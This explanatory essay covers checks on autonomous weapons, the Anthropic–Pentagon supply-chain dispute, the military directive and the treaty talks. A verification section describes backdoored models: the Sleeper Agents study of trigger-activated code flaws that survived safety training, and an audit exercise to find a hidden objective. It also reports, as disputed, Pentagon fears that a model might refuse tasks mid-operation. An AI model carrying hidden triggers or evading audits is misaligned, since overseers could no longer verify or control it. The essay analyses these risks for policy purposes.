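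The number of officials who must agree strongly affects the chance that a deployment is blocked, whether it is lawful or unlawful. In the table, officials are assumed to act independently, each with a 30 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful deployment and a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing a lawful one.

| Officials who must agree | Unlawful deployment goes ahead | Lawful deployment fails |
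|---|---|---|
| One, with no others | 70 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Any three of five | 84 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Any four of five | 53 per cent | 2 per cent |
| All five | 17 per cent | 23 per cent |

If the aim is to stop a tyrant, requiring approval from three of five officials is worse than relying on a single official, because the president can ignore two refusals. Requiring all five to approve stops most unlawful deployments but also nearly a quarter of the lawful ones. A country might accept that for sending armed machines into its own cities, where a day's delay is rarely fatal, but would be unlikely to accept it for repelling an invasion.

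Who holds the keys matters even more. If the president appoints five loyalists who each have only a 5 per cent chance of refusing, an unlawful deployment goes ahead 77 per cent of the time even when all five must agree. A senior judge, the leader of the opposition and a general whom he cannot dismiss, for example, would restrain him better. Five people are also much easier to threaten than 1,000 soldiers, so at least one keyholder should probably live where the president's guards can't easily reach them.

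The rule must also define a large deployment. If it covers any order for 100 machines or more, a president can avoid it by giving a hundred separate orders for 99 each. The limit therefore has to apply to the total number of machines in use.

### Checking a loyalty that does not show

A fleet of machines loyal to the law and one secretly loyal to the president behave the same way until the president gives an unlawful order, so somebody would have to tell them apart before then.

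Inspectors can check fairly easily that every machine runs the approved software, by comparing a short code calculated from the software with the one on record. This does not show that the approved software is safe. Testing helps, but a fleet that obeys unlawful orders in one out of 10,000 situations has a 37 per cent chance of passing 10,000 random tests. If it obeys them only after receiving a secret phrase, random tests will almost never reveal the flaw. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that behaviour triggered by a cue can survive standard safety training. They trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024, and the models still did so after the safety training.

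In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model failed. Inspectors from parliament or a court would therefore need that kind of access, which armies rarely give to outsiders, and the ruler must not be able to withdraw it.

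The Pentagon has a similar problem with its suppliers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the department and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, before anyone uses it in operations. Officials still warned that Claude was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later conceded in court that this risk was no greater with Claude than with any other such model. Citizens have even less reason to be sure about the Pentagon's software if the Pentagon cannot be sure about software it has tested itself.

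### The two limits Anthropic kept

The warning about hidden biases came out of a dispute over refusal by the supplier, the third place where refusal could occur. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the armed forces used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, so they existed only in the contract.

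The Pentagon did not at first treat the two limits as a danger, and it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new military platform, it told the company to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

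Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language for three months. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

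Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing that "we are very close here".

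### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different statutes, so Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* describes the dispute as being about who decides which tasks an AI tool can safely perform. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Lin found no support in the statute for what she called the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur.

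The appeals court in Washington, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought a financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during a war.

Lin decided the California case on 27 August, almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael. The government had also continued to discuss cooperation on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting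 the company of sabotage. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the Washington court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the decision depended largely on the verb "manipulate". The second statute covers "any person" who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas held that a company manipulates its model by training it not to perform certain tasks, even if the company means well. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the verb, listed with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", refers only to hostile or deceptive acts. Kevin Frazier makes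 a similar criticism on the legal site Lawfare in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), where he argues that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

The two courts can both be right about the statutes, because the statutes differ, but they contradict each other on free speech. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years, and that Amodei had published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, without any retaliation. The Pentagon acted only when the contract talks failed. This is good evidence that the refusal set off the exclusion, but weaker evidence that criticism played no part, since Michael's memorandum lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had increased. The failed negotiation also does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors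 from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military, a measure that only Lin had to judge.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but the September ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court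 will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Unreliable weapons and obedient ones

Anthropic has made two arguments against putting Claude in charge of autonomous weapons. In the negotiations, Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given the harm a mistake might do. He said the proposed limits came from knowing how the models fail and were not meant to second-guess the military. In interviews and in his January essay, Amodei also argued that soldiers can refuse orders.

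As AI improves, the argument from reliability weakens and would eventually fail, but the argument about soldiers gets stronger, because a reliable weapon also carries out unlawful orders reliably. A company that relied only on the first argument would have to drop its limit once test results were good enough, which might be just when a would-be dictator could use the weapon.

Anthropic never opposed autonomous weapons in principle, and Amodei said publicly in February that the company had offered to help make them more reliable. Its two limits would also have left a ruler many other options. Neither prevented the military from using Claude to help a human choose targets abroad, and a president with remotely piloted drones would not have needed Claude to fire their weapons.

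### The Pentagon's case

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want what Anthropic refused to supply, weapons that operate without human involvement, according to a Fox News story carried by the American radio station WFMD. The Pentagon objected to a contractor deciding the matter. On this view, soldiers are already bound by an elected president and the laws Congress makes, and a company that adds its own rules acquires what Hegseth called "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

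The Pentagon also worried that Anthropic's limits could interfere with urgent military operations. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. An officer responding to incoming missiles cannot wait for that approval. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract permitted the use of Claude in an operation overseas. Katsas concluded that the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". In Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he calls the possibility of overly constrained models shutting down during important operations a "deeply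 sobering prospect".

Supporters of the Pentagon accept that a company may turn down the Pentagon's business. In the America First Policy Institute statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a supplier that takes the business but keeps control over lawful uses of a system on which missions depend. The distinction is reasonable, because a general can plan for the absence of a weapon much more easily than for one that may not work.

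There is little evidence, however, that Claude would fail in battle. The government most often cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection to the disputed operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory issue updates. A future version might well refuse more tasks, but the Pentagon tests every new version and can keep the old one.

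The promise to stay within the law also protects only against what the law forbids. The Pentagon's weapons directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it. Anthropic told officials that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. If a president's lawyers decide that an operation is lawful, the supplier has no grounds to object under an "all lawful uses" clause.

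### Whether a company is a fit check

Nobody elected Amodei, and the next executive to refuse may have worse reasons. In 2022 Elon Musk turned down a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. He said he did not want his company to be complicit in a major escalation. Ukrainians fighting an invasion had good reason to resent a businessman's judgement about their war. A company might also refuse in order to negotiate a higher price, or to please the government of another country where it wants to sell.

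Companies are unelected, but so are soldiers who refuse to fire and most of the officials who might control an armed fleet. A company is more worrying because of its size and the kind of power it may have. If it can switch off an army during an operation, it could blackmail the government or help to overthrow it. Refusing certain uses before signing a contract is much easier to defend, because the government remains free to buy elsewhere. Anthropic's military contract contained roughly this kind of refusal.

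Refusal by a supplier is also a weak restraint. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so a president could have broken the contract without the company noticing. Training the model to refuse would have made it harder to misuse, but Katsas counted such training as manipulation. A supplier that sets limits it can enforce may now lose the contract.

A government can usually find another supplier as well. If four companies could do the work and each independently had a 70 per cent chance of refusing, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one would accept. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped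 its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. A ruler who finds no willing company can try to compel one, as Hegseth threatened to do, or download a model that its developer has released to the public.

A public refusal may still influence other suppliers and their staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, as did retired senior military officers. If skilled engineers at several companies refused the same work, the government would have much more trouble replacing them than it had replacing one contractor.

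The September ruling makes that less likely because it makes refusing alone riskier. Henderson warned that a contractor must now "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". According to the National Law Review, even ordinary features, such as the ability to cut off a customer who does not pay, could justify a designation. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but the court noted that its reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. A smaller company that depended on military contracts could hardly afford to refuse.

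## Laws and treaty proposals that require human control

A company that refuses alone may lose its contract to a competitor, but a law could bind every supplier and the government. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons yet, though the ordinary laws of war apply to them, as do the stricter standards for police use of force at home. Some governments have also added their own policies. The American policy is probably the most detailed, and people often misread it.

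### What the Pentagon means by human judgment

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the phrase refers to human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so a person does not have to approve each attack. For example, a commander could exercise this judgment by studying a valley, concluding that any tanks in it are hostile and launching a weapon that hunts for tanks there.

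Even this requirement depends on what counts as "appropriate". The US government wrote in 2018 that the term is flexible and that its meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. There is good reason for this flexibility, since a ship's missile defence and an armed robot on a street corner need different rules. But a standard loose enough for both forbids very little. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping the phrase without clarifying it.

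The directive's review process is more exact. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, each time from three senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the armed forces, must check that the design leaves room for human judgment and that there is a plan for testing and a preliminary legal review. They must also check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask for instructions. Before troops receive the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials check that tests have shown the weapon works as planned.

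Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this review unless they also have a mode intended for autonomous use. The exemption also covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive would do little to restrain a tyrannical president. One of its stated purposes is to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. That doesn't cover a massacre ordered by the president, because the killing would be intended. The reviewers all serve under the president, who can replace them. The directive also binds only the Department of Defense, not the FBI or the police.

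The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is uncertain for attacks on crowds. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it attacks only a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of targets, such as one model of tank, does not qualify as a specific group. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether a drone swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one if the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. If an operator could select "the crowd in the square at noon" as a group, the same uncertainty would apply to people who had fled into the side streets.

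### What Congress and the president have changed

Congress has mostly asked for information. Since 2023 its annual defence acts have required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, and to report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The act for 2026 also requires written, unclassified notice of every waiver, with the reason and expected duration. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, suggest that Congress should also be told when a waiver lasts longer than expected. Such notices could reveal a slow build-up of weapons. They would not help against a sudden seizure of power, because the Pentagon has 30 days to send them and Yoon's martial law in South Korea lasted less than one night.

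President Trump has pushed for faster adoption, and in June 2026 he ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict a system their missions depend on. This would prevent a company from shutting down a missile defence in the middle of a battle, but also from shutting down machines that a president had turned on his opponents.

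The military's targeting doctrine had already changed in April. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the unpublished text describes humans initiating actions in present practice, and possible future systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. Humans would then be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This may be consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing present practice.

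The Pentagon needs staff to follow even its existing guidelines for responsible AI. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. Officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The division that promotes the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

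Two drafts of the 2027 defence act would put more requirements for human control into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, finished in June, would require that operators can supervise and stop a weapon, and that the Pentagon keeps records of how the weapon selected its targets. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee largely endorses autonomous weapons and wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House version would have the Pentagon identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. Neither draft appears to require a person to approve every conventional attack, but the Senate version would forbid leaving the decision to launch nuclear weapons to AI.

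Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon also wants to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, an Autonomous Warfare Command, by October 2027. If that headquarters came to direct the drones as well as develop them, the president's orders to use them would pass through fewer officers.

### China, Russia and France

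In 2021, Human Rights Watch counted China among 40 countries that wanted new law on autonomous weapons, but noted that China wanted to ban only their use, which would leave it free to develop them. A Chinese working paper from 2022 describes an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, works without any human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped after launch, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways its makers did not expect. A weapon apparently needs all five features to be unacceptable, so a swarm that an officer can recall would be acceptable.

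Russia agrees in principle that people should keep control of weapons, but it holds that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of control. In February 2025 it deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator, according to Just Security.

France has renounced lethal weapons that would operate entirely outside human control and a chain of command. Its defence ministry took this position in 2021, after advice from an ethics committee, but kept the option of partly autonomous weapons that stay within limits set by a commander. Unlike Russia, France also wants binding international rules.

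China and France have very different governments, yet both most clearly reject weapons that escape their owners' control. A ruler fears such weapons at least as much as his subjects do. His subjects have more to fear from weapons that obey him exactly, and none of the three policies rules those out.

### Why the talks in Geneva produced no treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Governments adopted the ban on blinding lasers by consensus in 1995. Human Rights Watch reported that at the convention's 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most to stop the majority from opening treaty negotiations. The conference agreed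 only to ten more days of talks.

A group of government experts then worked on elements for an instrument and reached consensus on them before the next review conference, but did not decide whether the instrument should be binding. A 2025 draft would have prohibited weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. For other autonomous weapons, it called for human judgment and control suited to the context, for instance through limits on the types of target, the length of the operation and the area. "Suited to the context" is close to the American term "appropriate". Limits on time and area would still allow an officer to use a swarm in one public square for one hour.

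The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, and the parties wanted very different things from it.

- Campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol based on the experts' elements, as Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations explained beforehand.
- Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed to start treaty negotiations, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).
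- At least 50, including France and Germany, wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.
- The United States offered five years of work on non-binding guidelines, as WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* reports. Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules.

The US government argued in 2018 that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians, and officials have said that they may have to build autonomous weapons if rivals do. Guidelines would let the United States change its policy as the technology and its rivals change. Many countries that support a treaty would give up little by signing, since they have no prospect of building the most advanced systems.

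Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings during the talks, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The experts will continue through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the instrument should be binding. By then the governments that blocked a treaty will have had two more years to build weapons they would be reluctant to give up.

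### Leaving the great powers behind

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. The United States voted for both, but joined Russia in voting against one in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in the Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate an instrument, Anews reports. Assembly resolutions are not binding, and voting for one is much easier than pressing the United States in Geneva. Even so, campaigners counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favor of a treaty in Geneva.

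Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one without the others. In the 1990s, governments that had lost patience with the consensus rule in UN weapons talks negotiated a ban on anti-personnel mines by themselves and signed it in 1997. The UN General Assembly can also launch negotiations, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. 122 states adopted that treaty in 2017, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in either way could have much stricter terms, but the United States, Russia and China would probably not sign it.

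The ban on anti-personnel mines seems to have influenced some countries that stayed out. The United States never joined, but over time it stopped deploying these mines and reduced its stockpile, as WGCU notes. But the restraint was fragile. The United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the treaty.

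### A convention that does not cover riots

The choice between Geneva and another forum matters for the argument about rulers because the convention does not cover all violence within a state, a limit that diplomats seldom discuss. Under Article 1, as amended in 2001, the convention applies to civil wars as well as wars between states, but not to internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots and isolated acts of violence, because they are not armed conflicts. For parties that have not accepted the amendment, it covers little besides wars between states.

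A protocol with this scope would not apply to a government that sent autonomous weapons against a demonstration. It would not have covered the protesters in Tehran, Algiers or Antananarivo, and Iran is not a party to the convention. Human rights law would still prohibit the killing, but that prohibition did not prevent the killing in Iran in January 2026. The protocol would not protect peaceful marchers, whom soldiers are most reluctant to shoot. It would start to apply only if the opposition organised itself into an armed force and fought long enough for the violence to count as a civil war.

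The amended article lets later protocols set their own scope, so negotiators could avoid this with one sentence extending the protocol to internal disturbances. However, the experts' mandate for 2027 and 2028 centres on the laws of war, and governments that oppose any binding rule are unlikely to welcome one that also covers unrest at home.

Other weapons treaties differ on whether their bans apply outside war. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances, so the ban applies in peacetime as well. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but allows the police to use it on rioters.

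### Three rules and one list of names

If negotiators extended a protocol to cover force that governments use inside their own borders, how much it restrained a ruler would depend on the rule they chose.

| Rule | What it would stop | What a ruler could still do |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Machines that find and kill protesters by themselves | Have a few loyal operators approve the attacks |
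| A person approves each attack | Autonomous attacks on vehicles and buildings too | Have one loyal official approve every name |
| A person approves and also executes each attack | Machines that carry out an approved list | Recruit a few dozen loyal pilots |

The International Committee of the Red Cross favours a version of the first rule. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This would outlaw weapons such as a swarm instructed to kill everyone who carries a poster, while still allowing missile defences. But a weapon that attacks cars also kills the people inside, and a ruler might claim that a weapon homing in on mobile phones was aimed at equipment.

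Requiring approval for each attack closes that loophole, but one loyal official could still approve attacks on all 1,000 opposition organisers on the earlier list.

The third rule would make the president find more accomplices. Say he wants all 1,000 people on the list dead within one eight-hour night. If N is the number of attacks, t the time that each one occupies a person and T the time available, he needs about

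N × t / T

people to carry them out. A pilot who has to fly a drone to each victim and fire might need 20 minutes per attack, which means 42 pilots. If software does the flying and the pilot only has to fire, each attack might take one minute, and three pilots would be enough. So the rule would also have to limit how much of the work software may do, or how many machines one person may operate. With a limit of one machine per pilot, a ruler who wanted 1,000 machines over a city at the same moment would need 1,000 pilots, as many people as in the earlier example with soldiers.

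Such a limit would be disastrous for an army facing hundreds of incoming drones, and few governments would accept it in war. Because requiring human decisions puts forces at little disadvantage against a crowd, a country could adopt the third rule at home and a looser one in war.

### Inspecting a setting

Arms inspectors have traditionally counted things they can see, such as missiles and tanks, but a weapon's autonomy may be invisible. Just Security describes the Altius, an American drone that can apparently carry out a whole mission by itself but reportedly attacks only with an operator's approval. It is semi-autonomous because its users choose to run it that way. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that autonomy now also lies in the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. That software may run far away from the drone, so the drone itself may contain nothing forbidden.

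A government could defeat random inspections of its drones by removing a forbidden program before inspectors arrived and reinstalling it within hours of their departure. If it left the program in place on 200 of its 10,000 drones, inspectors who examined 100 at random would have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 200.

Inspectors might do better to count people and equipment. An air force with 10,000 armed drones and only 50 trained operators cannot have a person flying each drone. Designers could also build weapons that physically cannot arm without a signal from a console, and inspectors could check the circuit. These checks suit a rule that a person must carry out each attack better than a rule that a person must approve it, because approval may leave no trace except a name in a file. They still would not prove that a person carried out the attack, since a computer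 can also send the signal.

Investigating an attack afterward is similarly difficult. In 2021 a UN report described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in Libya, without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. A government that kills its own citizens controls the site, the wreckage and the logs, and could probably keep investigators from establishing for years whether a weapon had acted autonomously.

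A repressive government might well sign the first two rules, because it could obey them while giving up almost nothing and would gain some respectability. It has less reason to accept the third, which would force it to employ more people who might refuse orders. If it did accept that rule, it would have strong reason to comply until it faced an uprising.

### Sellers, technicians and later governments

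The case for a treaty is stronger if it constrains people other than the ruler, such as foreign arms suppliers. Many dictators cannot build sophisticated weapons and would have to buy them. The protocol on blinding lasers forbids parties to transfer such lasers to anyone, and a similar clause on autonomous weapons could block sales to a ruler who had not signed the treaty. The American directive currently lets the Pentagon approve foreign sales through its ordinary procedures. But a ban on transfers would depend on the main producers joining, and the United States, Russia and Israel are among the governments least willing to do so. It would also do little to stop someone from assembling a small drone from commercial parts and copied software.

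A treaty could also help companies and technicians. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" of Claude. If Congress had made it unlawful to use autonomous weapons against people, the contract would have excluded that use without the company having to impose its own limit. A technician whose commander told him to load such weapons could point to a law when he refused, and would have more reason to expect his colleagues to refuse too.

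Syria is probably the sceptics' best evidence. In 2013, under threat of American air strikes, Bashar al-Assad joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators appointed by the UN and the convention's inspectorate later held his government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed more than 80 people. Assad broke the treaty even though it had inspectors, near-universal membership and the backing of a taboo about a century old. An agreement on software settings would have none of these advantages at first. Sceptics conclude that only the governments nobody needs to fear would obey it, and that doing so would weaken them against the rest. The five countries that left the mine ban seem to have reasoned this way about Russia.

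The Chemical Weapons Convention removed most of Assad's declared stockpile, so he could no longer use those weapons. A treaty can also limit a leader who ignores the law if an earlier government obeyed it. South Korea was a democracy when President Yoon Suk Yeol sent soldiers into its parliament, and he had to use the army he had inherited. If a law-abiding government never buys machines that can clear protesters from a square without human control, a later president would have to build them, which would take time and involve people who might object. To have this effect, a treaty would need to forbid owning such machines, because a president who already has them can break a rule on their use in a single night.
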